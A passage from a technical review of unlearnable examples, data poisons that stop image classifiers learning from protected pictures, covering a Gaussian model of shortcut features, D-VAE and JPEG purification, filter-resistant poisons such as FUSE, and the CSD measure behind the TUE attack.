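Neither the similarity of perturbations within a class nor the speed of learning ranked the attacks above by strength. But in a simple mathematical model, one can calculate exactly how spread and distance affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one that made noise out of random patches, built such a model in their 2024 paper on purifying unlearnable examples. The model has two classes and two features, and the learner is the best possible classifier for the poisoned data.

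### The derivation

Each picture belongs to class 0 or class 1 with equal probability. The real feature, v_c, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c⁰ in class 0 and μ_c¹ in class 1. Its covariance matrix Σ_c, which measures how much the feature varies in each direction, is the same in both classes. The second feature, v_s, has the same distribution in both classes on clean data, so it carries no information about the label.

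The poisoner gives the second feature a different mean in each class, μ_s⁰ and μ_s¹, with covariance Σ_s. Within each class, the two features are independent. (The paper omits "within each class", but two features that both predict the label can't be independent overall.)

A Bayes classifier picks the class under which the observed features are more probable. For a single Gaussian feature v, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

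ln p(v | 0) − ln p(v | 1) = wᵀ(v − (μ⁰ + μ¹)/2), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁰ − μ¹).

The squared terms in v cancel because both classes have the same covariance, which leaves a weighted sum. The probabilities of independent features multiply, so their logarithms add. After poisoning, the classifier therefore picks class 0 whenever

w_cᵀ(v_c − midpoint_c) + w_sᵀ(v_s − midpoint_s) > 0, with w_s = Σ_s⁻¹(μ_s⁰ − μ_s¹).

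Before poisoning, only the first term exists, and the boundary passes through the midpoint between the real feature's two means. The second term moves that boundary by a distance

d = |w_sᵀ(v_s − midpoint_s)| / ‖w_c‖.

The victim applies the same rule to clean test pictures, where v_s is again unrelated to the class, so the boundary moves by a random amount from picture to picture. If w_s is much larger than w_c, the useless feature outweighs the real one and many clean pictures are misclassified.

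When each feature is a single number, the weight on the shortcut is w_s = 2a/σ², where a is half the distance between the shortcut's class means and σ is its standard deviation within a class. Doubling the distance doubles the weight, and halving the standard deviation quadruples it.

When there are several features and they vary independently, Σ_s⁻¹ makes the weight on each one equal to the difference between its class means divided by its variance. A feature whose class means coincide gets no weight, however widely the perturbations scatter along it. This is why a linear model could still classify EM noise despite its wide scatter.

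### A worked example

Suppose the real feature has mean +1 in class 0 and −1 in class 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Its weight is 2/1² = 2. Used alone, it gives an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. On clean pictures, the second feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

Now the poisoner moves the second feature's mean to +0.5 in class 0 and −0.5 in class 1, and leaves its deviation at 0.1. Its weight becomes 1/0.1² = 100, so the victim's score is 2v_c + 100v_s. For clean pictures of class 0, this score has

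mean: 2 · 1 + 100 · 0 = 2
variance: 2² · 1² + 100² · 0.1² = 4 + 100 = 104
standard deviation: √104 ≈ 10.2.

The classifier is right when the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(2/10.2) = Φ(0.196) ≈ 57.8%. By symmetry, its accuracy on class 1 is also about 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same steps give the other rows of the table. The typical shift is the distance the boundary moves when the second feature is one standard deviation from zero on a clean picture. For comparison, the real feature's class means are each a distance of 1 from the original boundary.

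| Shortcut in the training data | Weight w_s | Typical shift | Accuracy on poisoned data | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 84.1% |
| Means ±0.5, deviation 0.1 | 100 | 5 | almost 100% | 57.8% |
| Means ±0.5, deviation 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 92.1% | 83.7% |
| Means ±0.05, deviation 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 86.8% | 81.4% |

For the third row, the variance of the score is 4 + 4² · 0.1² = 4.16, and Φ(2/√4.16) ≈ 83.7%. For the last row, the variance is 4 + 10² · 0.1² = 5, and Φ(2/√5) ≈ 81.4%. Making the spread five times larger therefore weakened the attack more than reducing the distance to a tenth.

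The last two rows also show that a higher ratio of distance to spread doesn't always mean more damage. The ratio a/σ is 1 in the third row and 0.5 in the last, so the third-row shortcut separates the training classes better, but it does less harm on clean data. In this example, clean accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + (aτ/σ²)²)), where τ is the second feature's deviation on clean pictures. If the poisoner adds the same amount to every picture in a class, σ equals τ and the damage depends only on a/σ. In the third row σ is five times τ, and the victim gives such a widely scattered feature little weight.

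This suggests that a poisoner with a fixed budget should put the shortcut where clean images vary least, because the same shift of the class means is larger there relative to the spread.

### What the model leaves out

The Bayes classifier always uses the real feature, which has a weight of 2 in every row of the table. If the second feature were exactly zero on all clean pictures, accuracy would return to 84.1%. So in this model the victim has learned the content, but the shortcut outweighs it. A neural network, by contrast, may stop learning once the shortcut has lowered its loss, and never learn the content properly.

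The two-class model also can't explain accuracy below chance. On clean data the second feature is unrelated to the class, so at worst it reduces the classifier to guessing. Yet one of Fowl and colleagues' attacks reduced a ten-class classifier's accuracy to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Attacks like TAP, which push features towards a wrong class, need a further explanation.

The model's assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ren and colleagues shuffled EM perturbations within each class, so that each perturbation was related to its image only through their shared class, as the model assumes. This weakened the attack, so the model leaves out part of EM's strength.

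With more than two classes and a shared covariance, the same formula gives a boundary for each pair, so the restriction to two classes is less serious than the Gaussian assumption. Under that assumption, the formula gives a shortcut no weight if its class means coincide, yet autoregressive noise, whose class means nearly coincide in pixel space, still ruins classifiers. Yu and colleagues apply the model to an encoder's features, where the class means may well differ. But a victim trained from scratch learns its encoder from the poisoned pictures, so assuming Gaussian clusters in its features assumes part of what the theory should explain.

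### Why a pixel budget favours low spread

With a budget of 8/255, two class-average perturbations can differ by at most 16/255 at any pixel value, but the intra-class spread has no similar minimum. A poisoner who has used up the budget can raise w_s only by making the perturbations within each class more alike. Yu and colleagues therefore expect most unlearnable examples to have a low intra-class spread.

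They express this as entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. For a Gaussian shortcut with D numbers, the entropy within a class is

H(v_s | y) = (D/2)(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln|Σ_s|,

where |Σ_s| is the product of the variances if the numbers are independent. Halving the standard deviation of one number lowers the entropy by ln 2, or one bit. When the entropy is low, knowing the class is almost enough to reconstruct the perturbation.

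The argument switches loosely between pixels and features. The budget limits changes to pixels, but w_s depends on features, and an encoder can turn a small pixel change into a much larger feature change. Adversarial attacks search for such pixel changes, so they can create a large distance between classes in feature space without a low spread. This is why Yu and colleagues treat adversarial poisons as a possible exception. They list TAP and Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP) as the two of their eight attacks whose noise their method could not isolate.

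### Why an autoencoder might remove strong shortcuts first

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the picture from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Yu and colleagues train it to minimise

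‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(KL(z, N(0, I)), target).

The first term is the squared difference between the picture x and its reconstruction x̂. The second is the KL divergence between the latents z and standard normal noise, which limits how much information the latents can carry. The target sets how strict this limit is. The autoencoder is called "rate-constrained" because of this limit.

Their theorem says how far a predictive feature is from a standard normal distribution. Take one feature whose class means lie at ±a around their midpoint, with standard deviation σ within each class, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 overall. With r = a/σ (Yu and colleagues write δ for a), the KL divergence between this feature and a standard normal distribution satisfies

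½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 ≤ KL ≤ ½ ln(1 + r²).

The proof compares entropies. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with variance 1, and the KL divergence here equals that entropy minus the feature's. The feature is a mixture of two bell curves, one per class. The mixture's entropy is at least that of a single curve, which gives the upper bound. It is higher by at most ln 2, the information needed to identify which curve a point came from, which gives the lower bound.

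In the worked example, the strong shortcut has r = 5 and a divergence of about 0.94. The real feature has r = 1 and a divergence of about 0.01, because its two bell curves overlap so much that together they look like one.

Yu and colleagues then consider an encoder that must keep the divergence of each latent at or below a limit ε. Features with a small r already meet this limit and pass through unchanged, but the encoder has to map features with a large r to a distribution with a smaller r, which makes them less predictive. The decoder then rebuilds the image with a weaker shortcut, and on this account the strongest shortcuts should weaken the most.

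This last step is an informal argument, and it has a gap. The theorem concerns a feature's distribution over the whole dataset, while the VAE's loss compares the latents of each individual picture with the standard normal distribution. That loss penalizes transmitting any feature precisely, whatever its r, so training should favor the features that reduce the squared error most. A faint perturbation hardly reduces that error, and the VAE might drop it for that reason alone.

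### Purifying the pictures, and how JPEG compares

Ordinary image compression also damages these shortcuts. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes how JPEG converts a picture to one brightness and two colour channels, shrinks the colour channels and splits each channel into 8 × 8 blocks. JPEG then rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, divides the strength of each pattern by a constant and rounds the result. Weak, fine patterns often round to zero, a loss that people barely notice but that can erase a faint shortcut.

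A comparison of the VAE with JPEG has to account for how much each degrades the picture. Yu and colleagues measure this by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error, where higher values mean a more faithful copy. They trained VAEs with various targets on CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned by EM, RobustEM and random patches, and trained ResNet-18 on the reconstructions. At similar PSNR, the VAE gave higher clean accuracy than JPEG. Tightening the information limit helped at first by removing more of the perturbation, but eventually removed too much of the picture's content.

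Their full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that tries to reproduce the perturbation itself. Its input is the latents plus a learned code for the picture's class, and its target is the residual x − x̂, the part of the picture that the first decoder failed to rebuild. The purification has two stages:

1. Train D-VAE with a strict information limit, so that most of the perturbation ends up in the residual. Subtract the predicted perturbation from each picture.
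2. Train a new D-VAE on the results with a looser limit and subtract its predicted perturbation too. Finally, pass the pictures through it once more and keep the reconstructions.

The method needs no extra clean pictures. The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in every picture of a class, often to its maximum value. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values compress more.

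| Attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 10 | JPEG, quality 70 | D-VAE, second stage only | D-VAE, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 12.26% | 85.61% | 42.23% | 91.85% | 91.42% |
| Autoregressive | 12.50% | 84.97% | 80.01% | 91.39% | 91.77% |
| TAP | 25.44% | 84.99% | 57.45% | 90.97% | 90.48% |
| SEP | 6.63% | 84.97% | 59.09% | 90.76% | 90.74% |
| RobustEM | 22.43% | 84.40% | 63.39% | 82.06% | 86.38% |
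| NTGA | 11.10% | 78.97% | 60.19% | 78.62% | 89.21% |
| Random patches | 13.14% | 79.91% | 29.19% | 66.76% | 91.20% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 22.03% | 77.33% | 59.81% | 51.71% | 88.95% |

JPEG at quality 10 removes EM almost completely. ResNet-18 then reaches 85.61% accuracy, about the same as the 85.47% it reaches on clean pictures compressed the same way, so the remaining loss comes from the compression. Quality 10 is a harsh setting, with a PSNR of 22. At quality 70 the PSNR is 28, about the same as for D-VAE, but JPEG averages only 56.42% accuracy across the eight attacks, while D-VAE averages about 90%. D-VAE lowers accuracy on clean data only slightly, from 94.57% to 93.29%.

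Other simple compressions work against some attacks and fail against others. Converting pictures to greyscale raised accuracy to 73.63% for the random patches but to only 19.50% for EM. Yu and colleagues note that the original paper on this defence found EM less resistant to greyscale, so the result may depend on the code that generated the noise.

D-VAE also worked on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on EM-poisoned data from 1.08% to 74.80%, compared with 80.52% for training on clean data. Purifying CIFAR-10 and then training a classifier took 41 minutes on one GPU, while adversarial training took 229 minutes.

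### Poisoning a new model with the extracted noise

If D-VAE isolates the shortcut, the perturbations it predicts should work as a poison. Yu and colleagues added them to clean CIFAR-10 images and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result. They tested this model on clean test images and on the original poisoned training set.

| Source of the extracted noise | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Accuracy on the original poisoned pictures |
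|---|---|---|
| EM | 9.6% | 91.3% |
| Autoregressive | 12.9% | 100.0% |
| Random patches | 15.3% | 99.9% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 18.7% | 99.7% |
| RobustEM | 19.5% | 99.9% |
| NTGA | 28.6% | 99.9% |

The clean accuracies alone would be weak evidence, because the second decoder receives a class code, so its output can carry a class signal even when the input contains no poison. Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations D-VAE predicts for clean pictures can also act as poison. The last column is much stronger evidence, because the new model was not trained on the original perturbations and could barely classify clean pictures, so it must have recognised the original shortcut.

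D-VAE also needs few examples. After training on 500 EM-poisoned images, 1% of the dataset, it could generate perturbations for the other 99%, and a victim trained on all of them reached only 10.09% accuracy. With RobustEM, the victim reached 29.00%. This supports the claim that these perturbations have low entropy within a class, because a small sample would not be enough if each perturbation were largely unpredictable.

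### Does successful purification confirm the theory?

The purification results agree with the theory but don't confirm it. The best evidence for the role of the KL term comes from a comparison with plain autoencoders, which have a narrow middle layer but no KL term. At similar PSNR, VAEs removed more of the RobustEM noise and the random patches. But plain autoencoders removed EM noise about as well as VAEs did, so removing it doesn't require a KL penalty.

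The order in which the attacks disappear is harder to reconcile with the theory. The table of defences shows that the one-pixel shortcut, the random patches and NTGA survive best when D-VAE skips its first stage. All three have compact classes. According to Yu and colleagues, the first two use the same perturbation for every picture in a class. The cosine similarities showed that NTGA's perturbations are much more alike within a class than EM's. If a high ratio of distance to spread made a shortcut easy to remove, these three should have gone first, but the same procedure cleaned EM almost perfectly instead.

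Yu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the smoothness of the colour patches and the extreme value of the single pixel. That is plausible, but it means a perturbation's shape and size can matter more than its class geometry. They also concede that larger perturbations may survive better in the reconstructions. The theorem does not explain why they would, because doubling a perturbation's size doubles both its distance and its spread, leaving the ratio unchanged.

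These comparisons don't refute the theory outright, because they measure compactness in pixel space and the theory is about latent space. Yu and colleagues did not run a proper test, which would hold the size and smoothness of the perturbations fixed, vary their spread and distance separately in the latent space, and check which ones the VAE removes first.

### Shortcuts that survive filtering

A poisoner who expects JPEG compression can design perturbations to resist it. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), JPEG at quality 75 raised accuracy by an average of 38% across four kinds of unlearnable examples. JPEG's rounding step normally blocks gradients, so the paper uses a differentiable approximation while optimising the perturbations. The resulting perturbations resisted real JPEG much better, including at quality settings other than 75. Li and colleagues report similar resistance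 for BAIT, their attack on models that start from pretrained weights. BAIT kept accuracy near chance at most JPEG qualities and weakened only at quality 10, where compression visibly damages the pictures.

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) look at frequency more generally in *FUSE*. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned pictures after applying a low-pass filter, which keeps the low frequencies that carry a picture's broad shapes and removes the high frequencies that carry its fine detail. TUE is the attack from Ren and colleagues' paper.

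| Training data | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-100, unfiltered | CIFAR-100, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| EM | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| Random patches | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% |

The older attacks weaken under the filter, though not equally. Cai and colleagues say the attacks' effectiveness collapses, which is fair for TUE but not for EM on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rises by only about seven points. All these attacks remained strong under the opposite filter, which keeps only fine detail, so most of their useful signal must lie in the high frequencies. Wang and colleagues found that frozen early layers of a pretrained model suppress mid-to-high-frequency perturbations, so the victim's own network can filter in a similar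 way.

The Gaussian model suggests a reason for this concentration. Natural images vary much more in their broad shapes (low frequencies) than in their finest detail (high frequencies). A shift of a given size therefore stands out more from the clean variation at high frequencies, and the classifier gives it more weight. Cai and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Their method, FUSE, trains a network to generate perturbations that work at all frequencies, which they call spectral equalisation. As in EM, a surrogate and the noise are both optimised to lower the training loss. The difference is that at each step FUSE removes a random band of frequencies from the poisoned picture, and the rest must still let the surrogate predict the label. A second term rewards the noise for spreading its energy across the spectrum, measured by

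H(δ) = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v),

where δ is again the perturbation and P(u, v) is the share of its energy at frequency (u, v). Two further terms tie the low- and high-frequency halves of the picture together, mainly so that the low half picks up the class signal of the high half.

Random removal contributes most to the attack's resistance to low-pass filtering. Without it, accuracy after filtering rose from 10.13% to 57.35%, compared with 15.13% without the energy term and 17.00% without the links between the two halves. Unfiltered accuracy stayed between 9.41% and 11.50%. Two versions of an attack can therefore look equally strong in the usual test but differ greatly after a simple filter.

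FUSE also protects less well when the low-pass filter is combined with heavy JPEG compression. In tests by Cai and colleagues, accuracy rose from 10.98% at quality 90 to 35.16% at quality 20 and 54.56% at quality 10. FUSE still offered more protection than EM, for which accuracy was 81.93% at quality 10, but the results at the two lower quality settings are well above the near-random accuracy that Cai and colleagues claim across a wide range of JPEG settings.

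FUSE's resistance to D-VAE matters most for the theory. A victim model trained on FUSE-poisoned CIFAR-10 reached only 12.23% accuracy after D-VAE purified the data. Cai and colleagues describe FUSE as a class-wise method, so its perturbations should be similar within each class, and it is one of the strongest attacks on unfiltered data. According to Yu and colleagues, such a shortcut should be among the first to disappear. FUSE's perturbations are also slightly fainter than EM's, with an average PSNR of 39.35 compared with 38.71, so greater size does not explain why they survived.

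Cai and colleagues didn't measure spread or distance in D-VAE's latents. Their D-VAE accuracies for clean data and the four older attacks match Yu and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal, so they probably copied those numbers. If so, the table doesn't show that their own D-VAE could purify even one attack.

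## The ratio of spread to distance as a measure and a training objective

Ren and colleagues combined spread and distance into one number, the Classwise Separability Discriminant (CSD), and built an attack that deliberately lowers it. Their experiments give more direct evidence than comparing the spread and distance of finished attacks, because the poisoner controls the geometry.

### The definition

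For M classes with spreads σᵢ and distances dᵢⱼ between their means, Ren and colleagues define

CSD = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/(M − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (σᵢ + σⱼ)/dᵢⱼ,

which is the average of (σᵢ + σⱼ)/dᵢⱼ over all pairs of classes. A low value means compact, well-separated clusters.

In the two-pixel example, each class has a spread of √2 and the class means are 14√2 apart, so CSD is 2√2/(14√2) = 1/7, or about 0.14. For the poisoned pictures x + δ, CSD is 226.3/19.8, or about 11.4, although a straight line still separates the two classes. Ren and colleagues apply the formula only to δ, in pixels and without an encoder.

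The formula closely resembles the Davies–Bouldin index, a measure of clustering quality from 1979. That index uses the same ratio but averages only the largest ratio for each class. Suppose three classes each have a spread of 1 and means at 0, 2 and 20 on a line. The three pairwise ratios are 1, 0.1 and 0.11. CSD is their average, 0.40, while the Davies–Bouldin index is (1 + 1 + 0.11)/3 = 0.70. CSD can therefore indicate good separation even when two classes overlap, as long as most other pairs are far apart.

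### What a low ratio rewards

Halving every spread lowers CSD exactly as much as doubling every distance. In the Gaussian model, however, halving the spread quadruples the victim's weight on the shortcut, while doubling the distance only doubles it. The table continues the earlier worked example, in which the real feature alone gave 84.1% accuracy and the second feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean pictures. (For a Gaussian, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations.)

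| Shortcut in the training data | CSD | Weight | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means ±0.5, deviation 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 83.7% |
| Spread halved: means ±0.5, deviation 0.25 | 0.40 | 16 | 78.3% |
| Distance doubled: means ±1, deviation 0.5 | 0.40 | 8 | 82.3% |

The last two shortcuts have the same CSD, but the tighter one lowers accuracy about three times as much. This mismatch may matter little in practice, since a poisoner who has used up the pixel budget can't double the distance.

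CSD also doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Dividing every perturbation by 100 shrinks the spreads and the distances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, even though the picture's own variation would then hide the signal. CSD is also zero for any attack that gives each class its own fixed pattern, whatever the pattern looks like. The random-sign patterns described earlier have a CSD of zero, yet DenseNet-121 kept 80.63% accuracy when trained on them.

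CSD measures compactness, although Ren and colleagues present it as a measure of linear separability. EM noise largely lacks compactness, yet a linear model separates its classes perfectly.

### Contrastive learning

A scraper who suspects that the poisoning relies on the labels can train the encoder without them. Contrastive learning makes two random variants, or views, of each picture by cropping it, flipping it, changing its colours and sometimes removing them. The loss is small when the encoder gives the two views similar features and gives other pictures different ones. The common methods SimCLR and MoCo work this way, while SimSiam and BYOL only make the features of the two views similar. After training, the scraper freezes the encoder g and uses the labels to train a linear head h on its features, which is called linear probing.

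EM poisoning hardly affects SimCLR followed by linear probing. Ren and colleagues measured 90.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on clean data and 89.79% after training on EM-poisoned data. This is probably because the 5,000 aeroplane images share the same kind of noise, which helps a model recognise an aeroplane but not tell one aeroplane from another, as SimCLR's training requires.

He, Zha and Katabi designed a poison for contrastive learning in 2022. Like EM, it alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise, but both steps lower the contrastive loss. Each picture gets noise that makes its two views easy to match, so the encoder can learn the noise and ignore the picture. The method uses no labels, and its noise shows no visible pattern by class.

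### Adding CSD to a contrastive poison

Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), the attack by Ren and colleagues, adds the ratio to this contrastive loss:

minimise over θ and δ the sum of L_CL(f(T₁(xᵢ + δᵢ)), f(T₂(xᵢ + δᵢ))) + λ · CSD(δ, y).

T₁ and T₂ are the random changes that produce the two views, and λ sets the weight of the ratio. CSD does not depend on the surrogate's weights θ, so the poisoner does not use it to train the surrogate. The poisoner uses it only in the second step, when adjusting the noise and clipping it to 8/255.

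The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18. The victim's contrastive method is always the one that the poisoner used.

| Noise | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | 89.90% | 90.59% |
| EM | 14.74% | 89.79% | 89.18% | 91.43% |
| Random patches | 19.23% | 88.93% | 89.32% | 91.54% |
| Contrastive poison without CSD | 92.62–93.50% | 47.78% | 44.24% | 30.43% |
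| TUE | 10.03–10.67% | 52.38% | 63.38% | 35.57% |

Adding CSD to the SimCLR version cut supervised accuracy from 92.86% to 10.67%, so noise that had been almost harmless to a supervised victim became stronger than EM. On CIFAR-100, the same change cut supervised accuracy from 72.17% to 0.76%.

The gain came with somewhat weaker protection against contrastive training. Accuracy rose by less than five points under SimCLR but by nineteen under MoCo. The MoCo increase is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' claim that the two poisons do comparable damage.

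A scraper may also use a different contrastive method from the poisoner's. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested this in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*. TUE noise made with SimCLR left a SimCLR victim at 48.1% accuracy, but a MoCo victim reached 71.2% and a BYOL victim 79.5%. Noise made with SimSiam protected poorly against everything except supervised training. Even a SimSiam victim reached 81.8%, whereas Ren and colleagues report 35.57%. The two papers' supervised results agreed closely, at about 10%, so the protection that CSD is supposed to give TUE replicated well.

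### Moving the noise to other pictures

EM became less effective when Ren and colleagues shuffled its perturbations within each class. They ran the same test on other attacks and added a version in which each picture receives noise computed for a picture of a different class. Their definition requires only that the two classes differ. But noise drawn at random from all the other classes would barely predict the label, and the accuracies stayed low, so each class presumably received all its noise from one other class. For example, all the horse pictures might carry noise computed for aeroplanes.

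| Noise | CIFAR-10, own picture | Swapped within class | Swapped across classes | CIFAR-100, own picture | Swapped within class | Swapped across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 15.88% | 30.74% | 33.91% | 6.59% | 21.63% | 35.50% |
| Random patches | 14.07% | 13.59% | 13.15% | 2.13% | 2.44% | 2.73% |
| TUE (SimCLR) | 10.67% | 10.16% | 10.90% | 0.76% | 1.11% | 1.13% |
| TUE (MoCo) | 10.06% | 12.04% | 8.57% | 1.09% | 1.25% | 3.63% |
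| TUE (SimSiam) | 10.03% | 10.25% | 10.47% | 1.21% | 1.28% | 1.08% |

(Another table in the paper gives 30.15% for EM swapped across classes on CIFAR-10.)

The random patches and TUE work about equally well on any picture because their shortcut lies in the noise alone, and the victim model only has to learn a consistent link between noise and label. EM's noise also has such a link, but some of its strength comes from fitting the content, first of the individual picture and then of its class.

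CSD can't measure this loss of strength. Shuffling within a class doesn't change CSD, and moving whole blocks between classes only relabels the clusters, yet accuracy under EM on CIFAR-100 ranges from 6.59% to 35.50%.

Someone who keeps posting new pictures can reuse old noise if the shortcut doesn't depend on content. Ren and colleagues added noise made for CIFAR-10 to a reduced version of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The victim classifier reached 27.59% accuracy with EM noise, compared with 11.64% when they computed the noise for SVHN itself. It reached between 9.77% and 11.29% with the three versions of TUE.

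Noise can be reused on a dataset with more classes by mixing the noise of two old classes in some proportion α to make a new one, αδᵢ + (1 − α)δⱼ. When noise for ten classes was extended to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 this way, victim models reached 5.10% to 10.53% accuracy with TUE and 21.80% with EM. TUE noise computed directly for CIFAR-100 held accuracy to about 1%, so the reused noise was less effective. The mixed classes lie between the old ones, which brings classes closer together and raised CSD for the SimCLR version of TUE from 0.71 to 0.85.

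Later work has looked for other ways to tie noise to labels. *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* trains a network to produce the noise and uses contrastive learning to align each perturbation with its class label, so that the network relies less on the content of the picture. *Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) feeds the label directly to its generator as a 16-digit binary code. If there are no labels, it sorts the faces into clusters and uses the cluster numbers instead.

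### Is CSD the cause?

Ren and colleagues removed each half of the TUE loss in turn. With only the contrastive half, the poison barely harmed supervised training. With only CSD, supervised accuracy fell to 9.99% on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly lower than for most versions of the full method, and the CIFAR-100 figure is within their range. Models trained with contrastive learning still reached about 80% on CIFAR-10. Minimising CSD is therefore enough to produce a strong poison against supervised training, without any surrogate network.

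This doesn't establish that a lower ratio means a stronger poison. The natural experiment would vary λ, record the resulting CSD and plot it against accuracy, and Ren and colleagues report no such sweep. They do give the CSD of five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, which one can set beside the supervised accuracies:

| Noise | CSD | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TUE (MoCo) | 0.52 | 10.06% |
| Random patches | 0.55 | 19.23% |
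| TUE (SimSiam) | 0.67 | 10.03% |
| TUE (SimCLR) | 0.71 | 10.67% |
| EM | 1.74 | 14.74% |

The random patches have nearly the lowest ratio and leave the highest accuracy. That exception is a little uncertain, because in the swapping experiments the patches left accuracy at 14.07%, below EM. Accuracy is already at chance for all three versions of TUE, so comparing them can't show an effect of the ratio. EM's CSD also depends on who made the noise. The cosine similarities that Zhu, Yu and Gao measured for their EM noise imply a CSD of about 3.8, more than twice the value here, and that noise left ResNet-18 at 10.09% accuracy.

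Losses other than this ratio can also work. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the features of a class together and pushes other classes away, without computing a ratio. When Ren and colleagues used a loss of this kind to craft noise with MoCo, supervised accuracy was 10.12%, practically the same as TUE's 10.06%. MoCo accuracy was 66.46%, three points higher than with TUE, so the noise was less effective there. Any objective that clusters the noise by label may therefore have a similar effect.

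They also tried adding the EM loss to the contrastive loss in place of CSD. This was weaker than TUE against supervised victims, which reached 13.34% to 19.89% accuracy, but somewhat stronger against all three contrastive methods. Swapping the noise between pictures made little difference for the MoCo version. Accuracy was 13.34% with each picture's own noise, 13.61% after swapping within classes and 11.90% after swapping across them, so the noise could work independently of the pictures' content without CSD. CSD helped more when the noise was transferred to another dataset, though not always. On SVHN, victims reached 79.25% with the SimCLR version of the EM combination, against 11.72% with TUE. With the SimSiam version they reached 11.14%, slightly better for the poisoner than TUE's 12.93%.

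A contrastive poison can defeat supervised training even when its objective has no label term. Wang and colleagues made one with BYOL that reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.0%, although similar poisons made with SimCLR and MoCo left it at 94.5%. The BYOL poison didn't have this effect on CIFAR-100, where supervised accuracy was 74.7%. They don't explain why BYOL was an exception on CIFAR-10, but the result means that minimising CSD isn't necessary for a strong supervised poison.

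Zhu and colleagues used linear separability instead of CSD and looked for a relation with attack strength across a wider set of attacks. They computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with attack strength was 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise and 0.28 for that of the poisoned pictures.

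The least favourable evidence comes from face recognition. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) trained recognisers on poisoned photographs of 50 people. On full-size faces, EM cut accuracy from 70.0% to 7.4%, but TUE left it at 69.7% and the random patches at 68.3%. The two attacks that failed are the two with compact clusters. Oh and colleagues rebuilt all the attacks, so a faulty copy of TUE could explain its result; EM's success shows only that their version of EM works. TUE's noise may also have been too faint, since CSD gives the optimiser no reason to use the whole budget. In a related test, their TUE noise was fainter than EM's, with a PSNR of 36.5 against 32.9. But RobustEM's noise was fainter still, at 39.3, and it held accuracy to 18.0% on the full-size faces.

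### Alignment and uniformity

If a contrastive victim doesn't respond to compact classes, some other property has to explain which poisons harm it. Wang and colleagues tested two that researchers already used to describe contrastive encoders. For an encoder g whose features all have length one, they define

alignment: A = average of ‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(x))‖²,
uniformity: U = log of the average of exp(−2‖g(π(x)) − g(τ(z))‖²),

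where π and τ are random views and x and z are pictures drawn independently. A is small when two views of one picture have similar features. U is zero when all features coincide and falls as they spread over the sphere. Neither formula mentions a class.

Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned images, used the same encoder to measure A and U on the clean and poisoned sets, and subtracted the poisoned values from the clean ones. Large gaps mean that the encoder is much better at matching and telling apart poisoned images than clean ones, presumably because it relies on noise that the clean images lack. A head trained on the poisoned features then works poorly on clean features, even if it separates the poisoned ones well.

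| Attack | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 0.08 | 0.00 | 90.6% |
| EM | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| TAP | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| TUE | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial noise | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| Contrastive poison without CSD | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7% |
| SEP | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3% |
| Transferable poisoning | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4% |

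(Transferable poisoning combines a contrastive poison with adversarial noise.) Across all sixteen attacks tested, the correlation with SimCLR accuracy was −0.82 for the alignment gap and −0.88 for the uniformity gap. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the ten attacks that barely worked and the six that did. Among those six alone, the correlations weaken to about −0.61 and −0.17, respectively. The uniformity gap is therefore useful for telling which attacks work, but not for ranking them by strength, though six attacks are too few to be conclusive.

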